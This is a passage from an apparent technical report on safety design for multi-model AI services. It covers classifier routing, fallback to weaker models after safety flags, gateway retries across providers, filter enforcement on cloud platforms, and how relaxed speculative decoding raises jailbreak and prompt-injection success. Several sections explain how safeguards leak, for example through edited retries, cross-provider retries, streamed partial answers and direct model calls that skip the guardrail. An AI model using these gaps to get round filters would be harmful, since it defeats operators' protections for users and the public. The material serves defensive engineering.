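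SCRouter also depends on its classifier recognising security requests. The classifier identified 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% of those from nine new sources. It also misclassified 13.3% of ordinary requests from new sources, and these may go to a less useful model or get answers that are too short.

A rough calculation shows how much such misses could increase harmful answers. Suppose a service sends every harmful request that the classifier recognises to GPT-4o and the others to Mixtral, with the harmful-answer rates from the RerouteGuard experiment, 10.4% and 76%. The average rate is then 10.7% if the classifier recognises 99.6% of harmful requests, but 27.3% if it recognises only 74.2%. The calculation combines two unrelated studies, but it shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when requests are unfamiliar. On new sources, SCRouter still closed up to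 50.2% of the gap to the best choice, compared with 27.7% for the best competitor. A separate test is needed to establish whether this kind of routing beats a single fixed model on unfamiliar requests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues call SCRouter "not a safety guarantee", and they didn't test it on conversations of more than one turn.

### Sending sensitive topics to a fixed model

A simpler rule is to send every request on a sensitive topic, such as virology, to one chosen model, however easy the request looks. The classifier then only has to recognise the topic, as in the first stage of OpenAI's cascades. The operator can focus testing for that topic on one model and needs only one probe, if the model's activations are available. The safest model for the topic may not be the largest, as Foundation-Sec-8B's ranking suggests.

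Harmless questions on the topic go to the same model, so the operator pays more to answer students and doctors too. In the earlier cost example, suppose that 5% of traffic is on sensitive topics and the router would have sent 70% of it to the small model. Sending all of it to the large model moves 3.5% of total traffic and adds 0.035 × 9 = 0.315 units to the average cost of 3.7. That is an increase of about 9%, which is still far cheaper than using the large model for everything. The operator also has to keep other models from answering these requests when the chosen one is busy or fails.

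Topic rules and severity routing both depend on a classifier, and any harmful request it misses goes to the ordinary pool. Every model in that pool should therefore pass the common standard for the most serious harms, even if the operator sends sensitive topics to a fixed model. For less serious harms, an operator may reasonably accept some misses to keep a cheaper model in the pool.

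## Deciding what follows a flag

When a filter flags the question about collecting toxic gas, the service can refuse to answer, pass the question to a less capable model, pass it to a more careful one, or stop and ask the user what to do. The right choice depends on which property the operator has promised to keep.

### Four ways to respond

Blocking enforces a content ban on every request the filter flags, regardless of how the answering models would have responded. It is also hardest on people whose requests are flagged by mistake. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000 a day, so blocking would leave the 999 harmless requests unanswered.

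If flagged requests fall back to a less capable model, those 999 people get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The model also receives the 95 harmful requests, and if it answers 10% of them, nine or ten harmful answers a day reach users. A block would have stopped them all. An operator can accept this only if the most harmful answer the weaker model can give is tolerable, so a fallback suits a capability ceiling better than a ban.

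Sending a flagged request to a more careful model suits properties about how the user is treated, such as "someone in distress is pointed to help". But careful models are often slower and more expensive, and the user loses the model they chose.

Pausing leaves the decision with the user. This works when the safeguard protects that user, for example from an agent about to delete files nobody asked it to. It does little to stop a user who wants the prohibited answer, unless every option offered after the pause is safe. When a program runs overnight with nobody there to respond, a pause has the same effect as a block.

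Any of the four can lead to similar requests being treated differently, because one may score just above the threshold and another just below it. This matters less if the flagged user gets a slightly weaker answer than if they get no answer.

### Claude's rules for each category

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners with some safeguards lifted. At launch, flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one) went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable, and reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

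Where a flagged request goes now depends on its category. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which cover the company's own apps.

| Reason for the flag | From Fable 5 and 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
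| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Frontier model development | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | See below | Blocked | Blocked |

Flagged biology and cybersecurity requests go to different models because Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by different amounts in the two fields. In cybersecurity, Anthropic restricts Opus 5 too, so flagged requests have to go to the next model down. In biology, Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk, and gives it safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8.

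Attempts to make Opus 5 or 5.5 reveal its internal reasoning are blocked. For Fable, the help page still lists distillation among the requests that may fall back to another model, but the developer documentation recommends no fallback model for reasoning extraction. Falling back to a weaker model makes less sense here than in biology, because the aim is to protect the model's own reasoning, and Anthropic would also rather keep a weaker Claude model's reasoning private.

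### Why this is a capability ceiling

Under Anthropic's rules, a question about penetration testing that triggers a flag on Opus 5.5 may get a full answer from Opus 4.8. A content ban would instead require Opus 4.8 to refuse whatever Fable 5 refuses. Anthropic's stated concern is uplift, meaning help with serious harm that a malicious person couldn't have found elsewhere, such as through a search engine. The answer from Opus 4.8 adds little uplift because the model is already public and the user could have chosen it from the start, and it still helps a security engineer with an honest question.

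The ceiling applies only to requests that the filters flag. If they catch 95 of 100 harmful requests, the other five reach a model with Mythos 5's abilities, and that model's own refusals are the only remaining safeguard. The filters therefore limit how often users exceed the ceiling. To get closer to a strict ceiling, an operator can send a whole subject to the weaker model, as Anthropic did at launch for most requests about biology and chemistry. This meant that ordinary biologists also lost access to the stronger model for those requests.

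The amount of help users can get after a flag can also increase while the wording of the rule stays the same. When Anthropic began sending Fable's flagged biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, the statement "flagged requests go to a less capable model" stayed true, but users could get more help than before. An operator who has promised "no more help than Opus 4.8 can give" has to check each change of model against that promise.

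### Safeguards on the weaker model

A fallback model receives an unusually dangerous mix of requests. In the example above, harmful requests make up 0.1% of all traffic but 8.7% of flagged requests. Suppose the fallback model answers 2% of the harmful requests it receives. If it served all traffic, about 0.002% of requests would end in a harmful answer. If it served only flagged requests, the rate would be 0.17%, 87 times as high. An operator should therefore test the fallback model on flagged requests rather than rely on its record on ordinary traffic.

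A ceiling still allows whatever help the reference model can give, so the operator also needs a content ban. Opus 4.8 has its own safety systems, and if they also block a request, the user gets no answer and can only edit the message and try again.

### After the switch

In its apps, Anthropic shows a notice when the model changes and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Otherwise, a programmer might mistake a weaker model's work for Fable's and check it less carefully.

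The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so a false alarm affects later messages too. Suppose each harmless message in a 20-message conversation has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, independently of the others. The weaker model would answer 0.1% of messages on average if it received only the flagged ones, but about 1.0% if it also received every later message.

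Staying on the fallback model after a flag has a safety benefit, since a follow-up to the flagged request may look harmless by itself. Switching back to the stronger model may not last, because Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and notes from earlier conversations. The flagged text may trigger another fallback for as long as it remains in the conversation. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying, but that won't help if the flag came from a web page that Claude found. In that case, the user may have to start a new conversation.

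Repeated checks make it harder for a user to take an answer from Opus and have Fable improve it, but each edited retry is another chance for the filter to miss. With a 5% miss rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one miss in three attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The real figure is probably lower, because a filter tends to give similar texts similar scores. The risk from retries is still one reason to count a user's flags as well as judge each message.

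Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. Neither choice lets the original request bypass the filter, so the pause is safe even with a hostile user.

### A chain of models in the API

Developers who use Claude through its API have to enable fallback themselves. If they forget, flagged requests end in refusals, which makes the service less useful but no less safe.

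Most software treats the refusal as a success because, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it arrives with status code 200, which web services use for a request that worked. The "stop_reason" field contains "refusal", and another field usually gives a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Monitoring that counts error codes will miss these refusals, so developers have to log them separately.

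A developer can set the fallback to "default", which lets Anthropic pick the model for each category, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. Anthropic publishes the permitted fallback models for each Claude model. The default needs no maintenance, but Anthropic can change its choices, so a model the developer has never tested may start answering requests. A developer who has verified particular models should name them.

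Suppose a developer names Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8 as fallbacks for Fable 5, and a user asks for help with an exploit:

1. Fable 5's filter declines the request, and the API runs the same request on Opus 5.
2. If Opus 5's filter also declines it, the API runs it on Opus 4.8.
3. If Opus 4.8 declines as well, the developer receives that last refusal.

If Opus 5's filter allows the request, Opus 5 answers it, whereas Claude's own apps would have sent it directly to Opus 4.8. By adding a model to the list, the developer has raised the maximum capability available for cybersecurity requests.

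The fallback chain starts only when a safety filter flags a request. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the developer receives an ordinary error. If a fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the previous refusal and the name of a model to retry. A capacity shortage therefore leads to more refusals but never sends a flagged request to a model outside the list.

Streaming, which shows users the answer as the model writes it, slightly weakens the ceiling. If the filter stops Fable 5 halfway through an answer, the user keeps the text already shown, and the fallback model continues from it. The user then has some of the stronger model's help, and the weaker model has a better start than it could have written. Without streaming, the API omits the partial answer and the fallback model starts from the beginning. This is safer for an operator with a strict ceiling, but users wait longer to see any text.

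The API also keeps a record, for about an hour, of which model took over a conversation and sends later messages directly to that model. Anthropic describes this feature as best-effort and warns developers that the original model may run again at any time. The feature saves money on predictable refusals, but operators shouldn't rely on it as a safeguard.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that when one of several agents receives a refusal, only that agent moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable. The weaker agent may then pass its results to an agent still on Fable, and the ceiling holds only if Fable's filters recognise the problem in the text they receive. Fallback settings also don't carry over to model calls that a tool makes, so developers have to set them for each call.

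Anthropic uses billing to discourage people from probing its filters. It charges for refusals in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction even if the model has written nothing, and explains that false alarms are rare in these categories. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a thousand refused requests of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20. This might deter someone sending millions of automated requests, but not a patient individual.

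### OpenAI's measures against cyber misuse

OpenAI used a similar fallback in February 2026 for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the fallback initially applied mostly to whole accounts, and the company planned to move to checking individual requests. API request logs showed which model had answered. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, only an early test version displayed a notice of the switch at first, and OpenAI promised to add the notice to the other versions within days.

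Users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by proving their identity through a verified access programme. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the need for it with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from an owner who wants to repair the code or an attacker who copied it from someone else. A better filter can't distinguish between them if they type the same words, but information about who they are may help.

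For its newer models, OpenAI describes measures that mostly keep the request with the model the user chose. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, some requests about cybersecurity or biology trigger an extra check while the user waits. If the answer passes, it continues. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI may also offer a retry on Luna, a faster and less capable model without this check. The user has to choose the retry, and OpenAI says Codex won't switch models silently. Luna still has other safeguards, which it needs because users can switch to it while Sol's check is running.

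If an account makes many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run the additional check on everything that account sends to Sol or Terra. This can catch someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests, which a filter on single conversations would miss.

However, a count of flags also penalises people who work in the field. Suppose a security researcher sends 200 legitimate requests a day and the filter wrongly flags 2% of them, while an attacker sends 10 requests and the filter flags 30%. The researcher collects four flags and the attacker three, so a rule based on the count alone would restrict the researcher first. Using the share of flagged requests would avoid that error, but an attacker could then lower the share by sending harmless messages.

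GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into the model. No second model has to take over the conversation, but the design relies on Astra's own refusals. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI still runs separate classifiers, which have to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

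Astra also has a monitor for actions that the user didn't authorise. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops.

The API has stricter rules for GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, two specialised models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company temporarily suspends access once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and requests then return a "cyber_policy" error. It can also reject individual requests from customers whose contracts prevent it from retaining their data. If a developer sends a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend access only for the user in question, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, one user's behaviour can cause the developer's whole organisation to lose access.

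When an operator offers verified access, it can state the ceiling only for unverified users, because approved defenders may exceed it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders, many of whom had found that companies' leading models often refused their requests. Anthropic runs similar programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI limits Trusted Access in managed workspaces to approved internal users, so a company with access can't pass it on to its customers.

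### Sending people in distress to a more careful model

A weaker model would be the wrong choice for some subjects. When someone writes about suicide, a model may harm them by overlooking a warning sign or agreeing with a delusion, and a weaker model could make these mistakes more often.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI said that in its tests these models followed safety guidelines more consistently and resisted adversarial prompts better (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o, an older model, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He explained that in the routing test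 ChatGPT switched models temporarily, for single messages, and would name the active model if the user asked. Claude's users, by contrast, see a notice without asking and stay on the new model.

A false alarm does less damage when the flagged message goes to a reasoning model than when it is blocked. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 50 in 100,000. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 of the other messages. Blocking them would leave 1,000 people without an answer, while sending them to a reasoning model would make those people wait longer for an answer that may be just as good. An operator can therefore set a much lower threshold for routing than for blocking.

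OpenAI soon changed where it sent sensitive conversations. By October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), they went to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or let ChatGPT choose. OpenAI made the change to speed up responses. It had by then updated GPT-5 with advice from mental health experts. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading rated the new version 91% compliant with the behaviour it wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version.

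Those figures compare two models and don't test the router, but they show why a better default model is attractive. Suppose the default handles 77% of these conversations well, a careful model handles 91% well, and the classifier recognises 80% of them and sends those to the careful model. Then 88.2% are handled well (0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 77%). Making the careful model the default raises that to 91% and removes the classifier as a source of error. Routing remains useful when the careful model is too slow or expensive for all traffic, or when users insist on an older model.

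OpenAI has since reduced automatic switching for purposes other than safety. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 the company stopped sending difficult questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. This change to routing by difficulty doesn't show that safety routing ended.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a different approach and doesn't mention routing. It covers training that helps models notice risk as it builds up over a conversation, and "safety summaries" of earlier conversations. A separate model writes these short notes when there is a serious concern, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that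 extended over several conversations. The test cases were deliberately hard, so the gain in ordinary use may differ. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a mistaken note could still influence a later conversation.

### Retrying with another company's model

Gateways such as OpenRouter and LiteLLM, which connect developers to several companies' models, can send a request that one company refused to another company. By default, OpenRouter does this after a moderation flag if the next model on the developer's list comes from a different company. LiteLLM lets developers treat fallbacks after content-policy refusals differently from fallbacks after outages.

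How a company reports a refusal can affect whether a gateway retries the request. OpenAI's "cyber_policy" response is an error, so a gateway that retries after any error may pass the request on. Anthropic's refusal has the status code for success, so a gateway that checks only for error codes would return it to the user. A third model might write "I can't help with that" as ordinary text, which the gateway would also return. The same pipeline could therefore retry a request after the first kind of refusal but not the other two, for reasons unrelated to safety. Developers need to test each type of refusal with the gateway version and settings they use.

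Retrying flagged requests with another company's model can undo most of the filter's benefit. Suppose 100 harmful requests go to company A, whose filter flags 95, and A's model answers 2 of the other 5. If flagged requests end there, 2 harmful answers reach users. If the gateway instead sends the 95 to company B, whose model answers 20% of them, users receive another 19. The total rises to 21, more than ten times as many, even though A's filter flags the same requests.

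A ceiling on the fallback model's capability fails for another reason. Anthropic chooses fallback models that it considers less capable in the relevant field, and its API allows only those models as fallbacks. A gateway's list may be ordered by price or speed, and the second company's model may be better at hacking than Opus 4.8, or than the model that declined. Account-level checks are also weaker, because each company has only part of the user's history. Company A may record 95 flags against an account while company B receives the same 95 requests with no sign that A has already refused them.

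An operator can keep the benefit of several suppliers by using one fallback list for outages and another for safety refusals. After an outage, a request can go to any available model that meets the common safety standard. After a safety refusal, the pipeline should either stop the request or send it to a weaker model that the operator has tested on flagged requests. The pipeline also has to record the refusal. Otherwise, if a flagged conversation has moved to Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 then fails, the outage list could send the conversation to a stronger model at another company.

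## Designs that keep the stages consistent

A flagged conversation can reach a stronger model if a developer writes separate fallback lists for refusals and outages without keeping them consistent. An operator can fix each path a request might take, but every new model or setting adds more paths, so it is often better to choose a design in which a forgotten path does little harm.

### One check that every path must pass

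*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes one such design, complete mediation, in which the system checks every access to every protected object. It also describes a "protected subsystem", a set of procedures that other programs can enter only at designated points. In a pipeline, the answering models would sit inside the protected subsystem, and their text could reach the user only through a filter.

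A filter on the answer has to come after the last model that can change the text. If a service filters an answer in English and a small model then translates it into Spanish, the user receives a translation that nothing has checked. A filter on the request can't check the translation either, because it runs before there is an answer.

The pipeline in the cleaning-products example had 16 paths, and the service skipped the output check on half of them. If the service can't skip that check, eight paths remain, and all of them end at the same filter. Replies from an old backup model that everyone has forgotten also go through that filter. To enforce this, the operator has to ensure that only the component running the check can send text to users. Otherwise, a programmer in a hurry can bypass the check by calling a model directly.

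Filtering both paths doesn't make them equally safe, however. Suppose the small model gives prohibited answers to 2% of requests and the large one to 0.2%, and the filter catches 90% of these answers from either model. The rates fall to 0.2% and 0.02%, so prohibited answers still get through on the small model's path ten times as often. The filter may also catch a smaller share of the large model's prohibited answers if they are harder to understand.

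Complete mediation is hard to achieve. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become staples of security practice, but that complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

### Enforcement on Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft's model router, which runs on its Azure cloud platform, applies one content filter to all inputs and outputs, whichever model answers. The customer selects this filter for the router, and Microsoft tells customers not to set separate ones for the underlying models. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the filter runs both the prompt and the answer through its classifiers. For traffic that uses the router, this is close to complete mediation.

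Calls made directly to a model don't pass through the router's filter, so the customer has to set up an equivalent filter for each model called this way. Microsoft recommends direct calls for specialised work or where compliance rules require them, and the router for general requests. Customers who use Claude models through the router may also have a direct route they didn't plan for, because the router can use those models only if the customer has also deployed them separately.

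Microsoft calls a named set of filter settings a guardrail. An agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model, and an agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's. In Microsoft's example, the model has violence detection set to High, while the agent has it set to Low and has no setting for tools. The service then checks the user's messages and the final answer at Low, but doesn't check what the agent sends to tools or receives from them.

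Microsoft's documentation says the Low setting flags content of low severity and above, which would make it the strictest level, but also labels it "least restrictive", so customers should check how it behaves with sample texts. They should also test each agent separately, because some preview features have no effect on agents even when the guardrail includes them. A reply on Microsoft's support forum describes a custom filter that worked in the test window but not when an older type of agent called the same model. The reply adds that other users have reported very similar problems and that Microsoft is investigating the cause.

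In 2025, AWS introduced a condition that lets access policies require a guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*). These policies set out what a person or program may do in Amazon's cloud. If a call doesn't specify the required guardrail, Bedrock rejects it, so a developer who forgets the guardrail gets an error instead of an unfiltered answer.

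This protection has gaps wherever an access policy lacks the condition. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, warns that callers can then bypass the guardrail. Its rule *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* looks for such policies, including those that allow every Bedrock action. AWS also lets an organisation enforce a guardrail on every model request across its accounts. Administrators can exclude particular models or apply the guardrail to only part of the prompt, and each exclusion needs to be listed and tested.

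None of these rules covers a model outside Bedrock. Developers can send text from such a model to a Bedrock guardrail with a separate command, but if their code leaves out that step, the answer goes out without the guardrail's check. Bedrock also applies the guardrail to each model call and not to the finished reply, so a report that combines the results of five calls is not checked as a whole.

A gateway can instead run all its checks before it sends the request to a model. This takes little compute and applies the same checks to every request, but no filter checks the answer, so the gateway can't stop banned content in it from reaching users.

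A final check has to read every answer, and it delays text that the service would otherwise show immediately. It also concentrates the risk in one stage, because no later stage can catch what it misses.

### One written policy behind every stage

The other filters in the pipeline may still apply their own rules. For instance, the front filter might block a question about vaccines that the final check would allow. To prevent this, an operator can write one policy and use it to produce the training data and tests for every stage.

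Anthropic trains classifiers on synthetic examples that it generates from a constitution, its term for a set of rules about which content is prohibited and which is allowed. Cunningham and colleagues used the same procedure to train both stages of their first cascade, with a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on the same data, but with probabilities from a large classifier based on that model instead of yes-or-no labels. This trains a stage that uses little compute to imitate one that uses much more, including its uncertainty about borderline cases. It is a sensible way to make the two stages more consistent, though the probe performed about as well with yes-or-no labels.

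A shared policy also gives the operator one place to make changes. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. The company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then made new training data, retrained the classifier and verified that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests.

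When a policy changes, updating only some of the filters may not be enough. In a cascade that blocks a request only if both stages flag it, updating either stage is enough to allow something new. To prohibit something new, the operator may have to update both, because a first stage trained on the old policy may clear the request before it reaches the second stage. This can happen even if the second stage is a reasoning model that reads the current policy on every run, as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner does.

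Two classifiers can also disagree even when their training data come from the same version of the policy. The examples cover only some of the cases the policy's wording covers, and each classifier generalises from them differently. Even the same small model can vary between training runs, as ModernBERT did on unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifiers made partly different errors, although they all learned from the same distribution of examples.

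Different thresholds also cause disagreement, and in a cascade this is deliberate. Suppose two filters rank 1,000 requests in the same order, but the first flags the top 100 and the second flags the top 10. They disagree about 90 requests, yet the cascade blocks the same 10 that the second filter would block alone. The cascade misses a request that the second filter would block if the first filter clears it, so operators should measure how often this happens rather than how often the filters agree.

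If a shared policy omits a kind of harm, the training data for every filter will probably omit it too, and so will any tests based on the policy. Some of the tests should therefore come from people who haven't read the policy.

Products that share a policy may still enforce it differently. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Cyber under its Preparedness Framework, a company-wide policy on severe risks, but notes that its API and its programming tool Codex have different cybersecurity safeguards.

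### Letting the large model verify a small model's draft

Routers and conventional cascades save money by letting a small model write some of the answers, and those answers are only as safe as the small model. Speculative decoding also uses a small model but leaves the large model's behaviour unchanged. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method to make large models faster.

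A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the small model's. The method repeats these steps until the answer is complete:

1. The small model drafts a few tokens, say five, one after another.
2. The large model calculates its own probabilities for all five positions at once.
3. Starting from the left, the system accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small model does.
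4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which favours tokens that the small model proposes too rarely.
5. If the system accepts all five tokens, it draws a sixth from the large model's probabilities.

This saves time because moving data from memory, rather than arithmetic, often limits a large model's speed. Checking five tokens together can therefore take about as long as writing one.

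To prove that the large model's probabilities are preserved, consider the two ways in which token x can appear in the answer. In the first, the small model proposes x and the system accepts it. The probability of this is

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(q(x), p(x))

Let β be the sum of these values over all tokens. The system accepts a drafted token with probability β and otherwise rejects it.

In the second, the system rejects the drafted token and draws x as the replacement. Since max(0, p(x) − q(x)) equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)), these values add up to 1 − β over all tokens. The probability of drawing x after a rejection is therefore (p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))) / (1 − β). Multiplying this by the probability of a rejection, 1 − β, gives

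p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))

Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives min(p(x), q(x)) + p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)) = p(x), the large model's probability for x. This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so each complete answer has the same probability as if the large model had written it alone.

For example, suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the small model 0.4 and 0.6. The system always accepts A, and it accepts B with probability 0.3/0.6, or half the time. In 100 attempts, the small model proposes A 40 times and B 60 times on average. The system accepts all 40 As and 30 of the Bs. It replaces the other 30 Bs with As, because A is the only token that the large model rates as more probable than the small model does. The result is 70 As and 30 Bs, which matches the large model's probabilities.

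The proof holds for any small model, even one that picks tokens at random. A small model that readily helps with chemical weapons would slow the system down, because the large model would reject more of its tokens, but it wouldn't make harmful answers more likely. Every possible answer keeps the probability it has under the large model, so the guarantee extends to violation rates, equal treatment and capability ceilings, but the large model's flaws also remain.

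Leviathan and colleagues sped up an 11-billion-parameter translation model by 2.6 to 3.4 times with a 77-million-parameter draft model. An 800-million-parameter draft model had more of its tokens accepted but ran more slowly, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 to 1.7 times.

Speculative decoding speeds up generation without reducing the amount of arithmetic. If the large model accepts 80% of drafted tokens and the small model drafts five at a time, the system generates text up to 3.69 times as fast but does 1.63 times as many arithmetic operations. A router that sends easy requests to a small model avoids most of the large model's work, a saving speculative decoding can't match. Speculative decoding also requires both models' token probabilities, which rules out many models available only through another company's API.

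### Safety under relaxed verification

Developers can gain speed by accepting more of the draft, but they then lose the guarantee. If the system in the example accepts B 80% of the time instead of 50%, it keeps 48 of the 60 Bs and replaces 12 with A, giving 52 As and 48 Bs. If A begins a refusal and B begins a harmful answer, the share of harmful openings rises from 30% to 48%.

Leviathan and colleagues describe a relaxed version of the exact rule. The system multiplies the small model's probability q(x) by a number l between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the large model's probability p(x), so no token can have a probability above p(x)/l. The 80% acceptance rate corresponds to l = 0.625, which limits a token with p(x) = 0.3 to a probability of 0.48. With l at 0.1, translation was 5 times as fast as with the large model alone, compared with 2.5 times under the exact rule.

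This limit is much weaker for a whole answer. With l at 0.5, each token can become at most twice as likely, so a sequence of ten tokens could become up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely. Few sequences will come near that figure, but a harmful answer that is very rare under the large model may not stay rare.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, measured how six relaxed methods affect safety. They used two pairs of models, in which a Qwen or Llama model with 8 billion parameters checked the drafts of a much smaller one. They tested the models on 200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get prohibited answers, 200 prompt injections, which try to replace the intended task with the attacker's own instructions, and a set of programming and mathematics problems.

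The paper reports what share of the gap between the small and large models each method preserves. Converted back into ordinary percentages, the averages for the six methods are:

| Test | Large Qwen model alone | Qwen pair, relaxed | Large Llama model alone | Llama pair, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 10.5% | 26% | 8.5% | 34% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded | 18% | 42% | 17% | 36% |
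| Programming problems solved | 85% | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 93% | 90% | 82% | 79% |

A developer who looked only at mathematics scores might accept a three-point loss without noticing that two to four times as many jailbreaks succeeded. The averages include very permissive settings, so a cautious operator would see smaller losses. But with several methods, resistance to attacks often began to fall when the system accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, while scores on ordinary tasks did not start to fall until about 70%.

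One of the six methods, the speculative cascade, decides at each token whether to use the small model or defer to the large one. It uses the same accept-and-replace procedure as exact speculative decoding, but samples faithfully from a blend of the two models' probabilities, so its answers can have the small model's weaknesses. About 41% of jailbreaks succeeded with the Qwen pair and 37% with the Llama pair.

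Results for the other methods depended heavily on the model pair. One of them, FSD, preserved 93% of the gap in resistance to jailbreaks with the Qwen pair but only 61% with the Llama pair. So an operator can't assume that a relaxed method found safe with one pair will be safe with another.

With the exact method, about 16% of jailbreaks succeeded against the Llama pair, compared with 8.5% against the large model alone, although the proof implies equal rates. Rounding differences or mistakes by the language model that graded the answers could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, operators should test the software they run even when the method comes with a proof.

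The relaxed methods added this risk for little average gain in speed over exact speculative decoding on ordinary work. On the programming and mathematics problems, they made the large models 1.76 to 1.85 times as fast on average, compared with 1.65 to 1.85 times for exact speculative decoding. Popular software for running language models supports relaxed verification, so an operator who rents a model should ask the provider which verification rule it uses.

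Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the loss of safety with a bound on how much relaxed verification can change the average score on a test:

change ≤ D₁ · I₁ + D₂ · I₂ + … + D_T · I_T

D is how far the relaxed rule moves the probabilities at a given position in the answer, and I is how much the choice of token there can change the expected score. In the example, D is 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18. Suppose the model ends up refusing 95% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B, so I is 0.90. If the system relaxes the rule only for this token, the refusal rate falls by 0.18 × 0.90, or about 16 percentage points. The researchers found that D was largest near the start of an answer, where a model usually begins to refuse or comply.

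SecureSD uses the exact rule for the first tokens, then changes to the relaxed rule either suddenly or gradually. It reportedly cut attack success rates by 92.4% in the best case while keeping 99.8% of the speed-up. It gives less protection against answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. If exact speculative decoding is fast enough, it is the better choice for a service with a strict safety property.

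### Limiting what a cheap stage can decide

In exact speculative decoding, the small model only proposes tokens, and the large model's probabilities determine what the user receives. An operator can apply a similar rule to filters and routers by letting a small model block or escalate a request but never approve one. For example, a small classifier could stop an agent from issuing a refund, but only a more reliable reviewer could approve it. A classifier error may then inconvenience a customer, but it can't cause a payment by itself.

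Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on permission, so anything not explicitly allowed is forbidden. Microsoft's router follows this principle when a customer has chosen a subset of models, because it excludes new models until the customer adds them. But if the subset is empty, the router uses its default set, so a configuration mistake could widen the choice of models instead of narrowing it.

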